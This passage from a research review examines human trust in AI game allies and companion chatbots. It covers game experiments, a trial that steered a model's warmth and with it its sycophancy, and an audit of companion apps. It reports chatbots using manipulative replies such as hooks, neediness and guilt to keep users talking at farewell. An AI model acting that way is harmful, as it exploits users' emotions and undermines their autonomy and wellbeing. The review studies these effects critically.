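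They infer the blame from changes in play, but a player can hold aircraft back for other reasons. A player whose carrier has just taken heavy damage may want a reserve and have no opinion about either adviser. The same players became more cautious overall after their heaviest losses, which fits that simpler explanation. When a player stops using an ally after a defeat, that does not show that the ally caused the defeat, or even that she believes it did.

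### Repairing trust after a refusal

An ally can also disappoint a player by doing the right thing. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which the player searched a burning building with a robot and needed its help with half of the fires. Halfway through, the player called the robot and it did not come for 30 seconds. The player could not see that it was helping someone else leave the building.

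All 38 participants experienced this refusal. When it happened, half of them read "I'm busy," and the others read that the robot couldn't come because it first had to help someone evacuate. The rest of the game was the same for everyone. It paused at nine points so that players could rate their current trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
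|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. Its effect appeared later, as the robot went back to helping, and by the end the players who had received the explanation trusted the robot about as much as they had before. The other players regained about half of the trust they had lost, presumably because the robot's later help reassured them somewhat.

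Participants also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, but it showed almost no benefit from the explanation. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the group without an explanation and by 5.79 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues count this as further evidence that the explanation helped, because only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. The questionnaire covered the robot more broadly, so the refusal may have weighed more heavily there than in the game's question, which was about trust "now" and came just after the robot had been useful again.

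The comparison also does not show why the explanation worked. "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative, so a polite refusal without a reason might have worked just as well. Players also could not check the reason they were given. It was true, so those who recovered their trust were right to do so, but a false excuse in the same words would have looked identical.

Webb and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on how robots can repair trust. Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot had failed repeatedly, and none fully restored trust. Bai and Chen found that a robot's explanation repaired trust best when it blamed outside causes, and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. This is worrying because a developer who tuned an ally to regain players' trust quickly could end up with one that makes excuses.

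### Talking to the player when nothing has gone wrong

Explanations can raise trust even when no failure has damaged it. In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) had a robot tell players how much it trusted them. The 120 participants each had ten minutes to find and carry out six victims in a simple search-and-rescue game. Throughout the game, the robot updated its scores for how able and how willing the player seemed to do each kind of task. For example, if a player reported a critically injured victim where there was none, both scores fell by 0.4, the largest change in the system.

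In the basic version of the game, the robot did not mention these scores. One version displayed them as a bar chart, and four others also explained why they had changed, in text or in annotated charts. Players then rated their trust in the robot out of five. The average was 3.66 in the basic version and between 4.09 and 4.24 in the four with explanations. The bar chart alone did not produce a reliable increase.

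Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that explaining the scores raises trust but merely showing them does not. Their data don't quite support the second claim, because the bar-chart version did not differ significantly from the explained ones either. Five students each built one of the versions for a bachelor's project, so the versions differed in many ways.

Praise may account for part of the effect, since people tend to like those who think well of them. Nearly all players behaved well, so the robot's scores were high and its messages were mostly favourable, such as thanking the player for coming and saying that its trust in her had gone up. The researchers also recruited from their own social circles, mainly computer science students, some of whom may have wanted the project to succeed. Although some versions of the robot were rated higher, players followed its suggestions about equally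 often in all six.

Tone alone seems to have less effect. Van Schelven (2026) had people play a modified version of Codenames, a word-guessing game, with three language-model assistants designed to give similar hints but comment on the game in different moods. Players consistently ranked the neutral assistant as more useful than the optimistic or pessimistic one. They were ranking usefulness, not trust, but the finding is consistent with the Trust Game result that a warmer chatbot did not receive more money.

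### Allies in a commercial battle arena

*The Effect of AI Benevolence on Humans’ Trust* (2025), which concerns an AI assistant in a video game, reports that earlier research mostly examined how an AI's ability and integrity affect trust. Benevolence is harder to build into a game because AI allies are usually trained by rewarding them for winning. Two older experiments in *Honor of Kings* changed this approach. The first let allies and players exchange plans, and the second trained an ally to help with the player's own goals. The agents in both could play at the level of the best humans but could not hold a conversation, so they are now mainly of historical interest as AI, though the experiments remain useful as evidence about players.

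*Honor of Kings* is a popular battle arena game in which two teams of five fight across a map to destroy each other's base. Each experiment had 30 participants with at least three years' experience, half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%. They knew their teammates were AI agents but not which kind of agent they had in a given match. After every match they rated their teammates from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect).

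In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave AI allies and human players a shared set of commands. Each command specified a place on the map and something to do there within 20 seconds, such as killing the dragon. An ally's commands appeared on the player's minimap, and the player could send her own with the game's signal buttons. A separate part of the AI estimated the value of each command and chose which one the ally would carry out. The researchers compared this ally with a silent one that acted only on its own plans, and with one that exchanged commands but chose at random which to follow.

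The second experiment, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, began by asking the players what they wanted from a match. Their most common answer was a high personal score, ahead of victory. They also wanted to take part in more of the fighting, have more highlights and collect more resources. The researchers then rewarded the ally for its contribution to these four goals:

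gain = G − V

Here G is how well the player does on her own goals after the ally acts, and V is how well she would be expected to do from the same position with the original ally. If a player would normally collect 5 units of some resource but collects 7 after the ally leaves a monster for her to kill, the ally gets credit for only the 2 extra units.

Without the subtraction, an ally earns rewards for things the player would have done anyway. When the researchers trained an ally that way and tested it with a simulated player, it followed the player around the whole map and lost many more matches. The final version kept the reward for winning and added the reward for the player's gain.

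These are the results when one person played with four allies:

| Ally | Matches won, top 30% | Matches won, top 1% | Rating, top 30% | Rating, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: silent | 23% | 42% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2023: exchanges commands, obeys at random | 5% | 28% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2023: exchanges commands, chooses which to obey | 37% | 54% | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 2024: trained to win | 34% | 52% | 2.65 | 3.06 |
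| 2024: also trained to help with the player's goals | 30% | 46.7% | 3.95 | 4.19 |

The opponents differed between the two experiments, so win rates are comparable only within the same year.

The 2023 results do not show that visible plans make people like an ally, because the best ally both displayed its plans and responded sensibly to the player's. The researchers did not test an ally that responded sensibly without displaying plans. The ally that obeyed at random also displayed plans, and players rated it below the silent one. Lower-ranked players followed its commands only 41% of the time and higher-ranked players 36%, compared with 73% and 79% for the best ally. These percentages are the closest either experiment comes to measuring trust, and they suggest that players judged the plans on their merits.

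In 2024, players preferred the helpful ally although they won slightly less often with it. The percentages suggest about 150 matches with each ally at each level, so the differences would be only eight wins at one level and six at the other, well within the range of chance. But the helpful ally also won slightly less often in 10,000 games with a simulated player, so it probably did reduce players' wins. Players had little reason to mind, because they earned $5 a match and another $2 for a win, so the helpful ally cost them about ten cents a match on average.

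Players had been told in their instructions that their allies would help them with their individual goals. The original agent had not been trained to do this, and some players may have rated it lower because it didn't give the help they expected. One player complained of feeling "isolated and undervalued".

The researchers in both experiments worked for Tencent, the company behind the game, so their measurements should be separated from their claims about the product. They measured win rates, scores and ratings for 60 places across the two experiments. Gao and colleagues also write that their AI is already in use in games and that helpful allies are a low-cost way to keep novices interested. The claim about novices may be true, but the experiments did not test it, because experienced players filled all 60 places.

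### Winning, skill and novelty

Winning may itself lead people to report more trust in an ally. In the chess experiment, the 13 winners rated their trust in the AI at 3.36 out of six on average, and the eight players who lost or drew rated it at 2.44. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Winners reported a significantly stronger sense of being a team (2.82 against 1.94), but this was one of four such comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for all four.

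Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret because of how Nargund and colleagues matched the players. Each player faced an opponent close to their own rating, while the ally was always rated 1500. A player rated 600 therefore had an ally far stronger than the opponent, and a player rated 2100 had one far weaker. The lower-rated player was more likely to win and also had better reason to trust the ally. Varying the opponent's strength at random would have separated the effect of winning from the effect of having a good ally.

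The battle-arena results show that players care about more than victory. In 2023 ratings rose and fell with wins, and the ally that obeyed at random came last even though players thought it responded to their commands a little better than the silent one. In 2024 ratings rose while wins slipped, but the helpful ally also raised players' personal scores, by 16% in the top group and 22% in the other. Personal success may improve players' opinion of an ally as much as a team victory does.

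Better players do not seem to be better at using an AI ally. In the quiz tournament, teams of middling strength best balanced the risk of ignoring good advice against the risk of following bad advice. One strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much. The only team that lost points by muting its allies was also a strong one. Experts have more to lose by listening to a poor ally, but they may also be slow to notice when it can answer a question they can't. The tournament had only nine teams, so this pattern still needs to be tested.

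Novelty is the least studied of the three. The chess players had one full game with their ally, the firefighters about 20 minutes and the search-and-rescue players 10 minutes. The quiz sessions lasted roughly two hours. Only the battle-arena players spent longer, playing 20 or more matches of 10 to 20 minutes each. These players tried the different allies in the same experiment, so the general excitement of playing with an AI cannot explain why they preferred one to another. That excitement could still have raised all the ratings, and the appeal of an ally that hands over its resources may fade over hundreds of matches.

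### What small samples permit

The chess experiment leaves open whether winners trusted the AI more than the others did. The data are compatible with anything from 0.25 points less trust among winners to 2.1 points more. An experiment of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more on a six-point scale, so its failure to find a smaller one is weak evidence that none exists. In the firefighting experiment, which had 19 people in each group, the large, immediate drop in trust appeared in both groups and is convincing. The advantage of the explanation at the end of the game is less certain (p = 0.026), particularly because the questionnaire did not confirm it.

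Several of these experiments look larger than they are because each person made many decisions. The chess players made 1,167 moves, and the quiz teams made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an answer. This much data is good for describing how the participants behaved, but it is much less informative about other people, because decisions by the same person or team tend to be similar. Nargund and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this similarity when they compared moves. Gor and colleagues relied mainly on tests that treat each decision as independent, which makes their results look more certain than a sample of nine teams can support. If two of those teams had been unusually stubborn, the tournament's rates of ignored advice could have been quite different.

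## Controlled experiments with companion chatbots

Trials with companion chatbots can last for weeks, which gives people time to get used to a chatbot or become attached to it, but researchers seldom measure trust directly. In most trials, they instead ask people how much they enjoyed a conversation, how sad they were to stop or how comfortable they felt confiding in the chatbot, or they count messages. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that research on trust in automation covers only part of how people respond to a chatbot that adapts to them.

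The most detailed evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 3,534 UK adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had a single session.

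### Adjusting how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

All participants talked to versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B. At one extreme, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal.

The researchers controlled this from inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The researchers took about 16,000 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. From these they trained a further list of numbers, the steering vector v, which makes the first kind of reply more likely when it is added to the activations and less likely when it is subtracted. During a conversation, they changed the activations at one layer as follows:

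new activations = original activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers added to the model. At +1 they added all of it, at +0.5 they added half, and at 0 they left the model unchanged. At −0.5 and −1 they subtracted the vector, which made the model colder. In a preliminary study of 297 people, each increase in λ made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

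Written instructions would have been simpler, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, for example to talk like a close friend, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unchanged model also shifted easily, so the main comparisons are only between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

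Testing five levels of warmth is more informative than an on-off comparison because the effect may not keep growing as warmth increases. Suppose people rated the unchanged model 60 out of 100, the half dose (+0.5) 66 and the full dose (+1) 60. An experiment with only the unchanged model and the full dose would miss the half dose's effect. In the actual results, appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship were also highest at +0.5.

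The tested levels of λ were half a unit apart, so the true peak could be anywhere around +0.5. This weakens one of the paper's warnings. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score 100 chatbots on the same behaviour, and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of 0.28. They describe this as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, but 0.28 is almost as close to 0, the unchanged model, as it is to +0.5.

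The vector also affected the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. In tests outside the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but participants with a warm chatbot probably also had a more sycophantic one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

### What the participants did and rated

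Participants in the four-week trial talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of λ and a type of conversation, either personal and emotional topics or debates about UK policy. They also gave half of the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who began the conversations, 1,820 reached the last session. Everyone earned £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week they completed, so their attendance is not evidence that they liked the chatbot.

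Ethics reviewers at the AI Security Institute and Oxford approved the research, and participants gave informed consent. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, but people used it only for technical problems. Participants could use it to report sudden distress, but it was less suited to an attachment that grew slowly over the month. They also received educational material each week and, at the end, an explanation of the study's aims and advice on relationships with AI.

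The table gives the main ratings, all on scales from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much higher the average rating was for the warm chatbots than for the cold ones.

| Outcome | What participants rated | What it measures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How engaging the chatbot was | Appeal | 7.4 |
| Likeability | How much they liked it | Appeal | 5.4 |
| Helpfulness | How helpful it was | Perceived ability | 0.2 (not significant) |
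| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Attachment | 6.0 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood | Attachment | 10.3 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Willingness to disclose | 2.5 |
| "Reliance" | Wishing to talk between sessions; using its information or advice | Attachment and reliance combined | 2.7 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | Intended use | 5.8 |

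None of these questions was directly about trust in the chatbot. The closest was about comfort in sharing personal thoughts, because confiding in someone makes a person vulnerable. Comfort ratings averaged 68 across all versions, while the other attachment ratings averaged between 42 and 50. But participants knew they were in a supervised university study, so some of that comfort may reflect trust in the researchers. The researchers also had participants discuss with the chatbot whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. That task is closer to a paid trust game, but the researchers left its results for a separate paper.

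Warmth also gave some people a false idea of what the chatbot could do. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version were 13 percentage points more likely to think it remembered them. Someone who confides in such a chatbot partly because it seems to know her would be trusting it for an ability it lacks.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually occur together, but a gambler may feel drawn to a slot machine long after he stops enjoying it.

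Participants rated how engaging they found the chatbot after every conversation, as a measure of liking. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the warm versions led by only 4 points. The ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 over the month. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the cold chatbots more. A developer who trains a model on first impressions would overestimate how much more people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

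People rated the warm and cold chatbots as about equally helpful throughout, so the early advantage of the warm versions was in how pleasant they were to talk to.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster among people with a warm chatbot. Most of the rise came in the final week, which makes it hard to interpret. Participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were "finished this week". In the first three weeks they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but in the fourth they were losing it permanently. Their attachment may have grown, or the same attachment may have produced more sadness once the conversations were ending.

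Meanwhile, people's ratings of how connected and understood they felt fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with healthy human relationships, in which excitement fades but the bond deepens and brings benefits. Still, averaged over the month, people felt considerably better understood by the warm chatbots than by the cold ones, with a difference of about ten points. The slopes suggest that this difference shrank by only about two points.

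The question about future companionship is better evidence of wanting because its meaning didn't change in the last week. People who had spent the month with a warm chatbot said they were more likely to seek AI companionship, after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on this answer a month later. The trial did not follow people to see whether they acted on these intentions.

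The researchers also tracked how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues see signs of developing dependency in this last group. That label is strong, because they sorted people by the direction of each trend, so even a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in enjoyment would count.

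The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more convincing than the 23% itself. About one more person in 23 showed this pattern after talking to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The difference was one in 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to policy debates with a cold one.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) described "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, because people with severe addictions continue despite serious harm, and the trial did not find such harm. They suggest that heavy use may instead take time from healthier activities. That is plausible for someone who spends hours a day with a companion, but the participants' five to ten minutes would have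 taken little time from anything else.

### The goodbye test

Since people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down. Each person could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed to say goodbye earned nothing for the extra time.

Of those who had talked to a chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported more separation distress, averaging 66 points compared with 36 among those who left straight away. This supports the idea that choosing to say goodbye reflects attachment.

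Some people may just have been polite, which is why the comparison with the single-session group is useful. The odds of saying goodbye doubled after a month, which Kirk and colleagues describe as people being twice as likely to do so. If doubling the odds brought the share to 44%, it would have started at about 28%, making people roughly one and a half times as likely to say goodbye. The researchers also did not assign people to the two studies at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

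Goodbyes were most common at the moderate level of warmth but also fairly common with the coldest chatbot, so the warm and cold versions did not differ reliably overall. After saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% of people felt more negative about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels. Some of them may have stayed in the hope of a kinder ending, in which case staying would be weak evidence of how attached they were.

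### Effects on wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health. Neither score differed reliably between people with warm and cold chatbots. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and the data were compatible with a difference of at most 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is very small. The trial was large enough to detect a substantial average effect, but a few people could still have benefited or suffered greatly.

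Both groups talked to a chatbot, so this comparison cannot show whether four weeks of chatting is better than none. To test that, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session, again without random assignment. People who discussed emotional topics for a month were no better off than the single-session group, while those who debated policy reported slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. The paper's summary, that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, leaves out this small gain.

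In the four-week randomized trial, people assigned to discuss emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to debate policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. Spending a month discussing their own problems may also have made people more aware of them when they answered the questionnaires.

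Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month. Someone who judged a companion by how she felt on closing the app would reach a more favourable conclusion than the monthly questionnaires supported.

### When people choose how much to talk

Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations, but in another four-week trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, the amount of use varied from person to person. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

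On average, participants were less lonely at the end but socialised less with other people. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. Voice seemed at first to lead to less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal topics tended to become slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. This does not necessarily contradict Kirk's finding that emotional conversations increased attachment, because Kirk compared them with policy debates, whereas people in the open-ended group could also bring up their private lives.

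In the result that drew most attention, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that cannot account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so even the heavy users in this trial may not resemble people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

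Unlike the Kirk trials, this one reported on trust. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Fabes and colleagues call this "baseline" trust, which would mean that the trust came first, but the trial's own report does not establish that order. Even if the trust did come first, it might not have caused the dependence, because people who bond easily might both trust a chatbot quickly and come to depend on it.

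### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

How long people use a companion also depends on what happens when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

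They then audited six popular companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for attempts to keep the user talking.

They found such attempts in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The overall rate was 37% across the 1,000 farewells on the first five apps, and 31% across all 1,200 when Flourish is included. The paper's summary incorrectly gives the 37% rate for all 1,200 and calls them "real farewells", although the users were simulated and only the apps and their replies were real.

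The audit also doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On several apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and clingy replies may have suited those characters. Some of the replies they counted were mild. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect people. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

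| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
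| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages after the hook. The increase is so large because few people replied to the neutral goodbye. The hook kept people chatting for an average of 82 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, as people wanted to hear what Jessie still had to say. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative messages, though not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they stopped to tell Jessie off. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that enjoyment or guilt kept people talking. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", which an app would record as engagement.

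The neutral goodbye was not an ideal comparison because it closed the conversation, while the hook left something unsaid. A harmless question might also have drawn a reply, and the experiment did not test one, so it cannot show how much of the effect depended on manipulation. It does show that a single sentence can delay people who have already decided to leave. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not need a long relationship.

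Restraint, neediness and pressure all increased people's intention to quit, but the hook, which held people longest, did not. De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. Yet readers in his experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they noticed it at least partly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a webinar on the same research, De Freitas adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to continue out of curiosity.

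These experiments measured engagement, not trust, although rating how manipulative a reply seems is close to judging the chatbot's integrity or benevolence. It is also hard to generalise from participants' stated intention to quit to the behaviour of real users, because participants had read only a single exchange with a fictional app. Someone who has talked to Replika for months might find the same message just as manipulative but stay because she would lose much more by leaving.

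## What companion-app users report and what happened when the apps changed

Trials with companion chatbots have lasted a few weeks, and the researchers chose the chatbot. To learn about relationships that people started themselves and have kept up for months or years, researchers survey and interview users, read their donated conversations, and follow what they post when a company changes its app. This evidence is closer to ordinary life, but it shows less clearly what caused what.

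### Character.AI users a year apart

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how large a part the chatbots played in participants' daily lives and how much participants used them for company and confided in them. They also asked about well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from other people.

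People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and by then they confided in the chatbots more and used them more for company. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

Heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through later use. Early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. This indirect link was very small, with each standard deviation of more intense early use predicting well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

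Zhang and colleagues think chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for time spent with others, they no longer found a reliable direct link between chatbot use and well-being.

However, the researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, when they also measured well-being, so they cannot tell which changed first. Moving to a new city between the surveys could lead someone to see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and her answers would still fit the displacement explanation. The researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start, but that doesn't account for a later move.

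Dropout is another problem, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Nearly 60% of the original sample had stopped using Prolific, the survey site where the researchers had found them, so most of those who dropped out had not refused to take part. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start than those who didn't, had lower well-being, and were more likely to be single.

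Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this dropout with a Heckman correction. They used each person's answers to the first survey and the number of tasks she had completed on Prolific to estimate her chance of returning, then added a term based on that estimate to their main equations. The correction matters if, for example, the heavy users who felt worst were the most likely to drop out. Those who remained would then look healthier than heavy users in general, and the raw data would understate any link between heavy use and low well-being. The number of completed tasks is useful because it strongly predicted who would return but has no obvious connection with well-being. The correction still relies on assumptions about people's unmeasured reasons for leaving, and the researchers accept that it cannot remove all the bias.

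Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero, and leaving them out gave similar results. Intensive users were less likely to quit, but people who had sought company or confided a lot were no more likely than others to stay. People may therefore keep using chatbots more out of routine than because of a close bond, which is a reason not to treat continued use as a sign of trust.

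### How trust in a confidant grows

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. At first the participants saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it began to move closer to their views of those companions.

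Hwang and colleagues conclude that researchers can study companionship with a chatbot of their own, without data from the companies. The result also suggests that users bring part of the relationship with them to a new chatbot. Someone who finds her Replika attentive may start to find a generic chatbot attentive too after three conversations. But everyone in the study already had a companion and answered similar questions each week, so the scores may have converged partly because people settled into a way of answering. A comparison group of people who had never had a companion would have helped separate these explanations.

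Interviews give a better idea of what people are trusting. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week, usually general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Participants kept a diary for two weeks, with the option to share their chats, and then gave an interview.

All 24 users valued the convenience, including being able to reach the chatbot at any hour. Seventeen said they felt safe from judgement or gossip, and one reasoned that the AI "can't form opinions about you". This is an unusual basis for trust, because people have to judge whether a human confidant means well, while these users thought there was nobody there who could mean them harm. Their reasoning overlooks the company behind the chatbot, and only six of the 24 raised concerns about what might happen to their personal data.

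Trust usually grew gradually. Half of the participants recalled their earlier attitudes, from doubt that a machine could offer emotional support to a feeling that AI was unavoidable. Nine had started confiding almost by accident, after using the chatbot for other things. Eleven had checked its information, for instance against what a doctor had told them. Seventeen had learned to shape its replies by giving it more background, correcting it or rewriting their instructions. One liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond".

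When users shape a chatbot's replies, it gets more information about their situation, which can make it more useful. It can also become more agreeable, and it is hard for users to tell the difference. Half of the participants worried that AI tells people what they want to hear or that they might become dependent on it. Most of them also said that they stayed in control and judged the answers for themselves. They may have overestimated this ability, since many students in the earlier experiment adopted a misleading advisor's answer despite rating it as unreliable.

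### From confiding to taking advice

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for similar behaviour in 114 conversations with Character.AI and Replika that 110 adults donated. The donors came from a survey of 303 users, apparently the one Hwang and colleagues ran, so the two studies may share participants. The researchers left out conversations that were only role-play, because a character's feelings may not be the user's own.

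They went through the conversations message by message, looking for 14 behaviours connected with emotional overreliance. By this they mean reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens a person's own judgement. These were the five most frequent:

| What the user did | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treated the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Shared details of private life | 35 |
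| Treated its personal advice as trustworthy | 22 |
| Sought comfort or emotional support from it | 16 |
| Let it settle an emotional judgement | 13 |

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations. This figure doesn't measure how many users relied on the AI too much, because sharing private details and treating the AI as a companion are what these apps are for, and Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour proves dependence. The more worrying signs were rare. Only five conversations included a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people. The researchers found harm connected with the AI, such as distress or dependency, in 10.5% of conversations.

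Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages the researchers marked, so an average is a poor guide to both the typical user and the few who were most involved.

The table suggests how trust in a companion's care could become trust in its advice. For example, a user tells the chatbot about her marriage and gets advice that fits the details. This makes her feel understood, so she assumes the advice is sound. In time she may ask it whether she is "overthinking" a problem and accept its answer over her own view. But the chatbot has only her account of the marriage, so it could be wrong about her husband even if it remembers everything she said.

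Nguyen's counts do not show that individual users went through these stages in this order. Some of Volpato's participants went in the reverse order, asking practical questions first and confiding later. A caring manner also does not seem to be enough by itself, because participants in Kirk's month-long trial rated warm and cold chatbots as about equally helpful. What users disclose may matter more, because it lets the chatbot tailor its replies. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes research in which some Replika users said they had changed their habits because of their chatbot's advice.

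### When Replika stopped flirting

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt with users now replied with "let's change the subject".

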